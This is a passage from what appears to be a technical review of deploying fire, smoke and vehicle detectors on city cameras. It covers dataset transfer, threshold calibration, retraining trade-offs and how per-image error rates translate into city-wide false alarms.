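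In *SmokeBench*, plume size affected detection more than contrast did. GPT-4o, a general AI model from 2024, recognised smoke in 53% of the images with the smallest plumes and 93% of those with the largest. Its detection rate rose only from 74% for the faintest plumes to 78% for the most distinct. The contrast measure averages over the whole box around the smoke, including any clear background, so this comparison may understate the effect of faintness.

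Detectors can also miss smoke when no flame is visible. At thresholds where they found about 95% of all fire and smoke images, Sandireddy's two detectors missed fewer than 1% of the images showing both flame and smoke, but 8% to 9% of those showing smoke alone. This matters for a city because a fire inside a building or under a car's bonnet may show only smoke for its first few minutes. The detectors had trained on images from the same dataset as the test images, so the gap may well be wider on an unfamiliar street.

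At night, smoke is nearly invisible unless a lamp lights it. Flames can saturate the sensor and appear as white patches, much like street lamps. Many street cameras also switch to black and white after dark, which removes the colour that helps distinguish a flame from a headlight.

Some training sets contain no night images. Lostanlen and colleagues filtered them out because they wanted to detect smoke by day, which is reasonable for a lookout tower but matters to anyone who reuses the data for a street camera. Even on daytime images, their small detector reached an F1 score of only around 60% on the new dataset. If precision and recall were equal, it would have missed about four in ten plumes, and about four in ten of its detections would have been false.

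### Training on one fire dataset and testing on another

The broadest test of transfer comes from Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network that here sorts whole images into "fire" and "no fire", on each of eleven public datasets in turn. They then tested each version on all eleven. On test images from its own dataset, every version had an accuracy of at least 92%. On the others, the results ranged from excellent to absurd:

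| Trained on | Accuracy on its own test images | Tested on | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Det | 99.3% | Kaggle | 98.5% |
| DeepFire | 96.5% | FF-Det | 95.8% |
| D-Fire | 98.0% | DataCluster | 82.8% |
| FLAME3 | 98.2% | FiSmo | 19.4% |
| FiSmo | 94.4% | Kaggle | 15.0% |
| DeepFire | 96.5% | FiSmo | 4.1% |

The best results may be partly due to images that appear in more than one dataset. FF-Det, DeepFire and Kaggle each contain 1,900 images from search engines, and FF-Det and DeepFire share two authors. But overlap can't fully explain the results, because the network trained on FF-Det scored only 45.5% on DeepFire.

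The worst results are also strange, because half the images in the Kaggle set show fire and random guessing would score about 50%. To score 15%, the network must have labelled most fires "no fire" and most harmless scenes "fire". Either it had learned a cue that matched the opposite label in the new images, or someone mixed up the labels.

A high score can also come from a detector that labels every image "fire", if most of the test images show fires. The network trained on FLAME1, a set of drone footage, scored 84% on FLAME3, with 100% recall and 84% precision. Those figures would result if it labelled practically every image "fire" and 84% of the images showed one. It also scored 98% on DeepFire and 94% on DataCluster, but most versions of the network had 100% precision on those two sets, which suggests that nearly all the test images showed fires.

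Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues also trained YOLOv8 detectors, which draw boxes around what they detect, on five datasets. The D-Fire detector found 54% of the labelled objects in its own test set and between 7% and 16% in the other four. Sandireddy's two D-Fire detectors found 72% and 78% on the D-Fire test set, so this one was probably poorly trained.

The published results also contain errors. In one case, the average score over overlap cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95 is higher than the score at 0.5 alone, which is impossible because a stricter cut-off cannot raise the score. The experiment is good evidence that detectors trained on one fire dataset perform erratically on others, but its individual figures are not reliable enough to justify choosing a detector.

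A newer and tidier experiment points the same way. Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*, trained several networks on their own wildfire collection, GWFP, and tested them on FlameVision, a separate set of 8,600 images. They avoided two other test sets because these share camera footage with GWFP. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

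| Network | GWFP | FlameVision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.9 | 63.0 |
| Swin Transformer | 94.5 | 61.2 |
| ResNet50 | 94.4 | 81.9 |
| Their modified ResNet50 | 95.1 | 86.4 |

On GWFP, the four networks score almost the same, with ResNet18 slightly ahead of the plain ResNet50. A buyer who compared only those scores could have picked the network that lost 32 points on new images over the one that lost 12.

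Fog needed different treatment. GWFP includes "waterdogs", wisps of fog shaped like smoke, and Hamdan and colleagues had to estimate motion between frames to suppress the false alarms they caused. Motion helps because smoke usually keeps rising from one spot, while a fog bank drifts or thins as a whole. A two-stage system triggered by motion had a false alarm rate of 0.40% and a detection rate of 77.9% on the fog subset. Hamdan and colleagues describe this subset as containing no fires, so it is unclear which fires the detection rate refers to. If it applies to real fires in similar conditions, the system missed more than one in five.

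Moving between indoor and outdoor scenes is also difficult, which matters for tunnels, stations and bus depots. *Cross-Domain Fire Detection Across Indoor and Outdoor Scenes* reports 89.4% accuracy for the best network trained on indoor images and tested outdoors, and 79.1% in the opposite direction. Lamps, screens and shiny surfaces probably explain the difference by making indoor scenes more confusing. These networks had two advantages that a frozen detector lacks. They had already adapted to unlabelled images from the new setting, and the paper reports their accuracy at the training stage that did best on the test images.

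### Balanced tests, repeated pictures and doubtful labels

Many fire test sets contain about as many images with fire as without. Suppose a detector finds 95% of fires and raises a false alarm on 2% of images without fire. On a test with 1,000 images of each kind, it raises 950 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are real. On a street camera where one image in 100,000 shows a fire, the same detector would raise 9 or 10 correct alarms and about 20,000 false ones per million images.

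Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is higher on the street (98%) than in the balanced test (96.5%). Fire is so rare on the street that a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate there.

False alarms also cluster at particular cameras. A lamp that the detector mistakes for fire may appear only once in a test set, but a fixed camera films it all night. An average false alarm rate of 2% could mean that every camera raises occasional false alarms, or that most raise almost none and a few raise them every evening.

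Near-duplicate images can inflate the score further. Frames of the same fire taken a minute apart are almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector can get the test frame right because it memorised the training frame. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies. To prevent this, Lostanlen and colleagues put all images of a given fire into the same part of their dataset and kept only about seven per fire in the still-image version. They couldn't fully group the images in two older datasets by fire, because the file names didn't show which pictures came from the same one.

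Duplicates within the test set cause one event to be counted twice. Two of the fire images that Sandireddy's detector missed were near-duplicates. An earlier check of D-Fire found no exact duplicates, but it did not cover near-duplicates.

Labels can be doubtful too. One of the detector's "misses" was a large white plume from a power station's cooling towers, which the dataset labels as smoke but a fire service would want the detector to ignore. Some "false alarms" were small spots near the horizon on hillside cameras, and Sandireddy couldn't tell whether they were distant smoke that nobody had labelled.

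When error rates are low, a few mislabeled images can greatly distort them. If 5 of 1,000 images labeled fire-free contain real smoke, a perfect detector will have a measured false alarm rate of 0.5%, which is higher than the 0.40% that Hamdan and colleagues report for fog.

### Making several models agree

Running several detectors and raising an alarm only when they agree can reduce false alarms. In 2025, a team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering presented such a system for ordinary security cameras. A single model might mistake a red car or a sunset for fire, but this system raises a false alarm only if more than one model makes the same mistake. The best combination of models reached a detection accuracy of 80.6%.

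The system also tracks how the size and shape of a suspected fire change from frame to frame. This helps distinguish a real fire, which grows and flickers, from a picture of flames on a wall. The reported accuracy in removing false detections this way is 92.6%. But fog, steam and flapping red banners also move, and a distant fire may hardly change for several seconds.

Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms less if they make the same mistakes. If each raises a false alarm on 2% of images and their errors are independent, both do so on only 0.04%. If the same foggy images confuse both, the rate stays at 2%. Requiring agreement can also miss more fires. If each detector finds 90% of fires and their misses are independent, both detect only 81%.

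Models trained on the same images are unlikely to make independent errors. Sandireddy's two detectors had different designs, but both trained on D-Fire and their worst false alarms were similar. They were also almost equally weak on images with smoke alone, finding 91.8% and 91.4% of them. The NYU team trained its models on a custom dataset covering five types of fire, from ordinary materials to electrical and cooking fires. If that dataset has too few foggy streets or distant plumes, all the models will share that gap. A city that combines detectors should therefore check which images each one trained on, rather than assume that models with different names are independent.

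### General AI models as fire detectors

Vision-language models learn from a much wider range of images and can answer "Is there smoke in this picture?" without fire-specific training. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on that question. They used 112 frames with smoke and 84 without, from 17 wildfires filmed by fixed cameras.

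From a single frame, the models found between 51% and 64% of the smoke. They raised false alarms on at most 2 of the 84 clear frames (2.4%). That rate is low, but the sample is so small that even a model with no false alarms on it could have a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%.

Adding an earlier, smoke-free frame from the same camera raised detection to between 55% and 74%, with false alarms on up to 6% of the clear frames. This method suits fixed street cameras, which can easily store a picture of their normal view.

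Zhao and colleagues found a flaw in their own test that may account for part of that gain. The time between the two frames differed between smoky and clear examples, and each frame had its capture time printed on it. When they repeated the test on 168 of the frames, with the time gaps matched and the printed times hidden, detection still rose by about 6 percentage points on average. But the accuracy of a simple program that only measured how much the picture had changed fell from 73% to 54%, close to guessing.

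Open-weight models, which a city could run on its own computers, have a mixed record. In *SmokeBench*, the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models recognised 98% of smoke-free images but found only 4% of the smallest plumes. Idefics2 found 48% of the smallest plumes but raised false alarms on half of the smoke-free images, so it was about as accurate as chance at telling the two apart.

Newer open models still often get the details of fire scenes wrong. Li and colleagues tested ten of them on multiple-choice questions with four options, and supplied the type of scene each picture showed. The average score was 61.9%. The models scored 90% on whether people were present but only 58% on where the fire was. A human check found that only about 87% of the answer key was correct, so even a perfect model would lose some points.

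The low false alarm rate in *AI4Fire* suggests using a vision-language model to check alarms from a conventional detector. The model might recognise that a "flame" is a shop sign, or that a white cloud is steam from a kitchen. But it can only reject alarms, and some of the alarms it rejects will be real. If it recognised smoke in 64% of the frames the detector had flagged correctly, a detector that found 90% of the smoke would keep only about 58% after the check. The real figure could be higher, because detectors probably find mostly larger plumes, which vision-language models also recognise more often.

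## What can be adjusted without retraining, and when is retraining better?

Without retraining a detector, a deployer can change its threshold, its input resolution, which parts of the picture count, and how long a detection must last to count. These changes can remove many false alarms and recover some faint objects, but they can't make the detector recognise something it never learned. Retraining can do that if the new images come from the deployer's own streets. Extra training on another city's images may help less than raising the resolution, and too much of it makes the detector worse.

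### Setting the threshold from real fires

Many users keep a fixed threshold such as 0.25 or 0.5, but two detectors can have very different miss rates at the same threshold. Sandireddy's two D-Fire detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, had similar mAP@50 scores (0.746 and 0.771) on the dataset's 4,306 test images. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, while YOLOv5s missed 8.4%.

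The high miss rates came from a badly placed cut-off. Both detectors were very good at telling the images apart. Given a random image with fire or smoke and a random image without, either detector scores the first higher about 99% of the time.

An alarm system needs one score per image, but a detector returns many boxes. Sandireddy compared three rules for turning the boxes into a score. The "max" rule takes the highest confidence of any box. The "noisy-OR" rule lets weak boxes add up by computing 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃) from the three most confident boxes. Three boxes with confidences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 score 0.3 under the max rule and 0.61 under noisy-OR. The "area" rule works like the max rule but ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image, on the assumption that these are often noise.

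Sandireddy then chose a maximum miss rate and let half of the labelled images determine the threshold, keeping the other half to check the result. Over 200 random splits, the average miss rate was at or just below the target for both detectors and all three rules. For a 5% target under the max rule, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s, so 0.5 was too high for both. The price was this share of false alarms on images without fire or smoke:

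| Detector | Rule | 10% miss target | 5% miss target | 1% miss target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Max | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n | Noisy-OR | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n | Area | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s | Max | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s | Noisy-OR | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s | Area | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

Tightening the miss target from 10% to 5% adds at most about one percentage point of false alarms under the first two rules. Tightening it from 5% to 1% at least quadruples false alarms. The area rule does worst at 1% because it ignores small boxes, and in some of the hardest images the only evidence is a small, distant fire or a thin plume.

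### Why the calibrated threshold meets its target

The threshold is calculated from the detector's scores on *n* images that show fire or smoke, sorted from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the score at rank *k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Sandireddy's calibration halves each had about 1,150 such images, so for a 5% target the threshold was the 57th lowest score.

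Suppose a new fire image is exchangeable with the *n* calibration images, meaning that every order in which these *n* + 1 images could have arrived is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls below the *k*-th lowest calibration score with a probability of at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than α. Statisticians call this method split conformal prediction. Even a poor detector meets the target, but with a lower threshold and more false alarms.

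The rank has to be at least 1, so α(*n* + 1) must be at least 1. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 positive images, and a 1% target needs at least 99. With 18 images and a 5% target, the formula gives rank 0, and the guarantee holds only if the system raises an alarm on every image.

Nineteen fires is a bare minimum. With only 19, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, so a single fire without a box sets it to zero. With larger samples, the threshold also falls to zero once the share of fires without a box exceeds the target miss rate.

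The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 fires and a 5% target, the true miss rate has about a one-in-seven chance of exceeding 10%. The images must come from 19 different fires, because successive frames of one fire are nearly identical. Many cities won't have 19 recorded fires from their own cameras, let alone 99.

### When the guarantee fails

The weak point is the assumption of exchangeability, which here means that new fires have to resemble those used to set the threshold. Fires are much rarer on the street than in D-Fire, but this doesn't matter because only images with fire or smoke are used to set the threshold.

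Suppose haze cuts every YOLOv8n score to 0.7 of its value. A plume that scored 0.35 on a clear day now scores 0.245, which is below the threshold of 0.277, so it raises no alarm. The effect is the same as raising the threshold to 0.277/0.7 = 0.396 on clear days. On the original images, a threshold of 0.277 missed about 5% and one of 0.5 missed 17.3%, so the miss rate would rise to between those two figures (about 11%, if it increases linearly with the threshold). If haze also lowers the scores of lamps and clouds, false alarms will fall too, and operators may think the system has improved.

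The guarantee can fail even if each kind of fire looks the same as before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that errors exceed the target when the new data contain more of a harder group than the calibration data did. In D-Fire the harder group is the smoke-only images. YOLOv8n missed 8.2% of them and met its 5% target only because it missed fewer of the easier images. If 80% of a city's fires showed only smoke at first and the rest only flames, the overall miss rate would be about 7.5%. A deployer could set the threshold from smoke-only images instead, but this would cause more false alarms.

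The straightforward remedy is to recalibrate. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting a new representative calibration set for each domain. For a city, that could mean one set for tunnels and another for open streets.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own predictions as labels to try to avoid the labelling. On three standard small-image datasets, this reduced the damage from shift, although the model had to give longer lists of possible answers. The approach seems poorly suited to fire detection. Nearly everything a detector labels as fire on an ordinary street is something else, such as a street lamp, so the threshold would reflect the scores of false alarms. The fires the detector misses would not enter the calibration set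 at all.

### Higher input resolution

A higher input resolution can produce boxes where there were none, which a lower threshold cannot do. The 15-pixel flame from the earlier example shrinks to 5 pixels at an input width of 640, but only to 10 pixels at 1,280.

The best evidence comes from the cross-city competition described earlier. Kim trained a detector on images resized to 704 by 704 pixels. Running the same frozen weights at 1,120 by 1,120 raised the average precision on the hidden test from 0.327 to 0.365. The score rose from 0.153 to 0.192 for medium objects and from 0.052 to 0.066 for small ones, a relative gain of 27% that still leaves the small-object score very low.

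Pham and colleagues raised the input size of their winning entry from 880 to 2,400 pixels without changing the weights, which improved the score from 0.422 to 0.463. The score fell at sizes above 2,400 pixels.

The main drawback is the extra computing power required. Kim's change meant processing 2.53 times as many pixels, and Pham and colleagues' change more than seven times as many, so one graphics card can serve fewer cameras. Enlarging the picture can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, which limits the benefit for New York's 240-pixel-high images. Because the scores change with resolution, the deployer also has to set the threshold again.

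Setting the input size incorrectly can also undo the gain. Kim meant to test a wide input of 1,280 by 736 pixels, but the software took the first number as the height and squeezed the pictures into a tall shape. The score dropped to 0.306, below its starting value, and Kim found the cause only when auditing the run records. A city that made this mistake would still see boxes on the screen, and it couldn't measure the drop without labelled local images.

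### Masks and rules over time

A mask makes the system ignore detection boxes in a marked part of the picture. This suits sources of false alarms that stay in one place, such as the street lights that triggered one of Sandireddy's detectors. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) lists chimney smoke, clouds and fog as other sources. A mask can handle chimney smoke, but not clouds or fog, because they move.

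A mask also hides a real fire in the same spot. One safeguard is to discard a box only if more than half of it lies inside the mask. Suppose the mask over a chimney measures 100 by 200 pixels. If the roof catches fire and the smoke box grows to 300 by 200 pixels, at most a third of the box is inside the mask, so the system still raises an alarm, but later than it would have without the mask. A mask over a lamp may be needed only after dark, and it won't cover the lamp's reflection on a wet road. If an operator turns the camera, the mask covers the wrong place.

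Rules that track detections over time can filter out false detections that come and go. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) applied five checks to the output of a pre-trained fire and smoke detector. A box must reach a confidence of 0.40 for fire or 0.55 for smoke, cover between 0.3% and 85% of the frame, have a plausible colour, and persist over several consecutive frames. After an alert, the system temporarily suppresses further alerts for the same spot.

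On 49 short video clips, the raw detector found all 24 fires but raised at least one false alarm in 13 of the 25 clips without fire. With the checks added, it found 23 fires and raised false alarms in only one clip without fire. This is an excellent trade-off for a system with frozen weights, but the sample is small, and short clips are weak evidence of how a camera would perform running all night.

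The same work shows that filters can remove many correct detections when they are applied to single images rather than video. On single D-Fire images, the confidence, size and colour checks cut false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9%, but detection fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour check caused more than half of the lost detections. Video makes up for this because a fire appears in many frames. If each frame passes the filters with a probability of 0.536, independently of the others, it takes about 12 frames on average to get three passing frames in a row, or between two and three seconds at five frames a second. But if the filters reject a plume because it is grey, they will probably reject it in every frame.

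Copying these settings from a system meant for nearby fires would make a street-camera system miss most distant ones, because of the size check. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.3% of the area is a square 79 pixels wide. The plume from the previous section, 2 metres across and 500 metres away, is about 7 pixels wide, so it would fail the check in every frame, however long the system waited.

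Waiting helps detectors find fires that grow. The 2022 wildfire system sometimes missed the first smoke but detected every fire in its evaluation once the plume was larger, five minutes or more after the smoke began. Per-image miss rates can therefore understate how well a detector eventually finds fires. A five-minute delay may be acceptable for a hillside fire but is long for a fire in a road tunnel.

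### More training on another city's images

A supplier may offer a detector with extra training on traffic images from another city. A better validation score from that city is weak evidence that the upgrade will help elsewhere. For a competition entry, Kim trained a detector for six more passes through the source city's images, this time at 1,120 pixels, and its score on validation images from that city rose from 0.767 to 0.789. But on the hidden mixed-city test it scored 0.347, while the frozen version without the extra training scored 0.365 at the same resolution.

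The comparison isn't entirely fair because Kim evaluated the retrained detector with a confidence threshold of 0.05 and the frozen one with 0.01, so the retrained detector lost some low-confidence boxes that could have raised its score. With a different detector, Pham and colleagues gained only 0.001 by lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02, which suggests that the mismatch explains little of the 0.018 gap. But the retrained detector's recall fell from 0.652 to 0.532, as one would expect if the higher threshold had removed many boxes. The competition server has closed, so Kim can't repeat the test and draws no general conclusion about fine-tuning.

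Pham and colleagues found that longer training hurt their largest model as well as their small baseline detector. Five passes through the source city's images worked best, and training for 10 or 15 lowered the score.

These were mostly single runs, and small changes to the training recipe could shift the result a lot. When Pham and colleagues raised the training resolution from 880 to 960 pixels, the score fell from 0.463 to 0.430, but at 1,080 pixels it rose to 0.475. These changes are larger than the gap Kim found between the frozen and retrained detectors, so it would be rash to conclude that source-city training always hurts. Still, a supplier can't assume that training longer makes the detector better in another city.

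### Training on local images

Local images are a different matter. The large gains on Bengaluru's buses and trucks came from about 21,000 local images, on which Sharma and colleagues trained several COCO detectors further. The size of the overall gain depended heavily on the design, as the average mAP@50:95 for cars, buses and trucks shows:

| Design | COCO only | After local training |
|---|---|---|
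| YOLO11-X | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| DAMO-YOLO-L | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| RT-DETR-X | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| RT-DETR-S | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The first three designs performed almost equally before the training but very differently after it. RT-DETR-S rose from last to second. A city that plans to retrain therefore shouldn't choose a design by how well it performs before retraining.

Few cities could copy the labelling effort, which took 565 students, with about five people checking each image, but they may not need to. Sharma and colleagues first trained a detector on only about 2,700 images labelled by paid experts, then used it to produce the draft labels for the students. This detector scored about 0.70 on some 300 other expert-labelled images. That test isn't comparable with the one in the table, and its images came from the same group of about 200 cameras as the training images. Still, the score suggests that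 the first few thousand images bring much of the benefit.

Other recent experiments point to even smaller numbers, though none of them used street cameras:

- *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) tested COCO-trained detectors in fish farming. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 training images. All three YOLOv8 sizes reached an mAP@50 of 0.9 with 400 images, while some other models had not reached it with 1,000.
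- *RailSafeNet* (2025) fine-tuned YOLOv8 for a camera on a tram, using a dataset with 234 labelled people, 172 cars and 11 trucks. The average mAP@50 rose from 0.667 to 0.756. With so few trucks, their gain from 0.600 to 0.651 means little.
- *Toward Scalable Co-located Practical Learning* (2026) studied a detector after a small change of camera position in the same room. Training only on images from the new position gave an mAP@50 of 0.815. Training on the old position first and then the new one gave 0.848, so the old labels were still worth keeping.

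For vehicles, a few hundred labelled images per camera type seems a reasonable first attempt, as long as they include enough examples of each class to be detected. A random sample of several hundred frames may contain thousands of cars and hardly any mini-buses. The frames should also come from many cameras rather than a single junction.

Retraining can also make boxes fit better. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) found that a COCO-trained YOLO26 placed vehicles less accurately in roadside images, and that fine-tuning on real roadside images improved both detection and the overlap between predicted and labelled boxes. This matters when an alarm depends on which lane a stopped car is in.

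Retraining a fire detector is harder because a city has few local fires to train on, though it has plenty of footage of its own lamps, steam and sunsets. For a separate weapon detector, Dumitru and Spînu included unlabelled pictures of phones, wallets and bank cards in the training set, so that training penalised the detector for calling them weapons. The same approach could teach a fire detector to ignore a city's street lamps. The training set would still need fires from elsewhere, or the detector could learn never to report a fire. Someone also has to check the "fire-free" frames, because an unlabelled plume among them would train the detector to ignore smoke.

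### Adapting without labels

Two other approaches are meant to give the benefits of local training without anyone having to draw boxes. In unsupervised adaptation, developers train on labelled source images together with unlabelled images from the new place. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods for finding cars in aerial photographs of Utah, using each of two other image collections as the source. In nine of the ten comparisons, the adapted detector scored lower than a detector of the same design trained only on the source images. One method reduced the score from 53.1% to 29.0%.

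When annotators recorded only whether each Utah image contained a vehicle, without drawing boxes, every method that used these labels beat the unadapted detector of the same design. Fang and colleagues' method, which also generates artificial training images, reached 69.3% with that design. Aerial photographs differ a lot from street-camera images, but yes-or-no labels cost so little that a city could try them before paying for boxes.

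Test-time adaptation changes the weights while the detector is running. *TTA-DAME* (2025), an entry in a contest on driving scenes, uses a "mean teacher", in which one copy of the detector labels the incoming images and a second copy trains on those labels. The first copy's weights follow a slow average of the second's. To limit how far the weights drift, the system randomly resets some of them to their original values. It also combines three specialised models. The paper reports better results on the contest data.

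The method can reinforce the detector's mistakes, because the detector trains on its own labels. If it labels a lamp as fire every evening, each evening's training can make it more confident in that error. Pham and colleagues warn that such noisy labels can make a model collapse. Deshmukh and colleagues describe test-time adaptation as barely explored for detectors. Their open questions include how to avoid collapse and which parts of a detector can safely change.

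Letting a detector keep adapting is also risky for emergency alarms. If a deployer tests a detector in March and lets it adapt until June, nobody has tested the version running in June. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but only once, so the deployer can test the version that will run. For now, fine-tuning on labelled local images is much safer.

### What retraining can break

Retraining can also remove abilities the old detector had. If the new images contain no motorcycles, nothing in the training penalises the detector for getting worse at detecting them. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) describes it as a problem for YOLO detectors that learn from data arriving in stages. The paper's method significantly reduces forgetting by mixing stored old examples into the new training data and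 making the new detector imitate the old one's output.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a detector forget what it learned before. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) trained YOLOv8 to detect fruit, without special precautions against forgetting, and found that it lost very little of its performance on COCO. Forgetting can also affect some parts of a detector more than others. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) traced most of the loss in Faster R-CNN, an older design, to the part that classifies objects, while the part that predicts their boxes forgot little. A stopped-vehicle alarm that accepts any class might still work after that kind of forgetting, but a fire alarm would not if the detector started labelling smoke as something else.

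When a city fine-tunes a detector, the detector is more likely to get worse in certain conditions than on certain classes. A detector fine-tuned on Bengaluru's daytime images, for example, might become worse at night, and daytime tests wouldn't reveal it. The deployer therefore also has to compare the old and new detectors on night images, rain images and rare classes, including any that the retraining wasn't meant to improve.

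High scores after retraining can be misleading for the same reasons as a supplier's scores. Fahim (2024), in *Finetuning YOLOv9 for Vehicle Detection*, trained a detector on Bangladeshi vehicles, including rickshaws and other local types, and proposed running it on Dhaka's street cameras. It achieved an mAP@50 of 0.934, but on test images from the same collection as the training images. About 4,000 of the collection's 9,058 images came from Facebook, and 1,791 were altered copies of other images. The random split into training and test sets came after the copying, so some test images may be near-duplicates of training images. Fahim reports no score for the detector before fine-tuning and no test on street-camera footage, so readers can't tell from the 0.934 how much the retraining helped or how well the detector would work on Dhaka's cameras.

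Retraining also changes a detector's confidence scores, so any guarantees for a threshold calibrated on the old weights no longer hold. Kim suggests checking whether retraining helped by validating on cameras or locations kept out of the training set. A retrained detector needs the same local validation as a frozen one before its alarms have any effect.

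## How many false alarms would a whole city receive?

A city with 500 cameras would receive about 18,000 false fire alarms a year if each camera raised one every ten days. If the same cameras caught 45 real fires in that year, about one alarm in 400 would be real. These inputs are illustrative, but the same calculation works for any city. A detector can therefore do very well in a published test and still be unsuitable for dispatching fire engines.

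### Three different "false alarm rates"

People use "false alarm rate" for at least three quantities:

- The false alarm rate per image is the share of images without an event that raise an alarm.
- The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that correspond to no real event.
- False alarms per camera-day count separate alarms over time, however many images each one lasts.

At a threshold of 0.25, Sandireddy's YOLOv8n detector flagged 95.7% of the D-Fire test images with fire or smoke and 2.4% of those without. Dumitru and Spînu report that 2,005 of the 4,306 test images show no fire or smoke. The detector therefore raised about 2,200 correct alarms and 48 false ones, so 2.1% of its alarms were false (the false discovery rate).

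On a street camera that sends the detector one image a second, the same 2.4% means about 2,070 falsely flagged images a day. Suppose the camera sees one ten-minute fire in ten years. In that time, the detector would flag about 570 images of the fire and 7.6 million images without one.

| Measure | D-Fire test images | One street camera |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate per image | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| False discovery rate, if every flagged image is an alarm | 2.1% | 99.99% |
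| False alarms per camera-day | Cannot be calculated | Up to 2,070 |

Detectors may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary streets than on D-Fire, because many of D-Fire's fire-free images show scenes that resemble fire or smoke. But a small test on ordinary images can't confirm this. Even the models that raised no false alarms on Zhao and colleagues' 84 clear frames could still wrongly flag 3.5% of such images in the long run, or about 3,000 a day.

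### Waiting for five images in a row

Raising an alarm only after several flagged images in a row would reduce false alarms. If errors were independent from one second to the next, the chance of five in a row would be 0.024⁵, or about 8 in a billion, and each camera would raise about one false alarm every four years.

A lamp or a fog bank doesn't disappear after a second, though. If the detector mistakes it for fire once, it will probably do so again in the next image. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the probability that another false image follows a false one. The daily number of separate runs of false images is then 2,070 × (1 − *r*), and a share *r*⁴ of them last for at least five images. The per-image rate is 2.4% in every row of this table:

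| Average length of a run | Runs per day | Runs of five or more per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (independent errors) | 2,020 | 0.0007 |
| 2 seconds | 1,040 | 65 |
| 10 seconds | 207 | 136 |
| 100 seconds | 21 | 20 |
| 1,000 seconds | 2 | 2 |

The five-image rule removes nearly all the false alarms from brief flickers but hardly any from long-lasting look-alikes. The per-image rate doesn't determine how long runs of false detections last, so the deployer has to measure the reduction in false alarms on continuous video.

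Results on short clips don't translate directly into alarms per day. After filtering, Dumitru and Spînu's system still raised a false alarm in one of 25 harmless clips. If the clips were each a minute long and typical of a street, that rate would be about 58 false alarms per camera per day. The rate on a real street would probably be lower, because harmless clips in a fire test tend to be difficult ones.

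The count also depends on the cooldown, which is how long the system suppresses repeated alerts for the same spot. A lamp that the detector mistakes for fire throughout a 12-hour night would cause 720 alarms with a one-minute cooldown and 12 with a one-hour cooldown. A supplier can therefore report fewer false alarms per camera per day by lengthening the cooldown, without improving the detector. But with a one-hour cooldown, a real fire that starts beside the lamp may raise no new alarm for up to an hour.

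### From one camera to 500

Take the illustrative city again. It has 500 cameras, 50 fires a year are visible to them, and the system detects 90% of these fires. After persistence rules and merging, each camera raises 0.1 false alarms a day, which is about 20,000 times fewer than the 2,070 false images above. In a year, the city receives:

- 50 × 0.9 = 45 true alarms
- 500 × 365 × 0.1 = 18,250 false alarms

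In general, let *N* be the number of cameras, *E* the number of visible events a year, *d* the detection rate and *f* the number of false alarms per camera-day. Then:

share of alarms that are real = *dE* / (*dE* + 365*Nf*)

A better detection rate barely changes the result. If the system found all 50 fires, one alarm in 366 would be real instead of one in 407. To make a difference, the city has to reduce the false alarms. For a desired share *s* of real alarms, the highest tolerable rate is:

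*f* = *dE*(1 − *s*) / (365*Ns*)

For half the alarms to be real, each camera can raise at most one false alarm about every 11 years. If the city accepts nine false alarms for every real one, each camera can raise at most one false alarm about every 15 months.

Adding cameras can lower the share of alarms that are real fires. A new camera films more lamps and sunsets that can trigger false alarms, but it detects few additional fires if it covers a quiet street or one that another camera already covers.

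Stopped vehicles are a much easier case because they are common. If 20 vehicles a day broke down in view of the 500 cameras, about one alarm in four would be real at the same detection and false alarm rates.

A supplier that claims "zero false alarms" should also state how many hours of video it tested. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tests alarms for covered or tampered-with cameras and reports no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours. The paper calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 7.9 per camera-day, at 95% confidence. Across 500 cameras, that would be almost 4,000 false alarms a day.

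### When many cameras raise alarms at once

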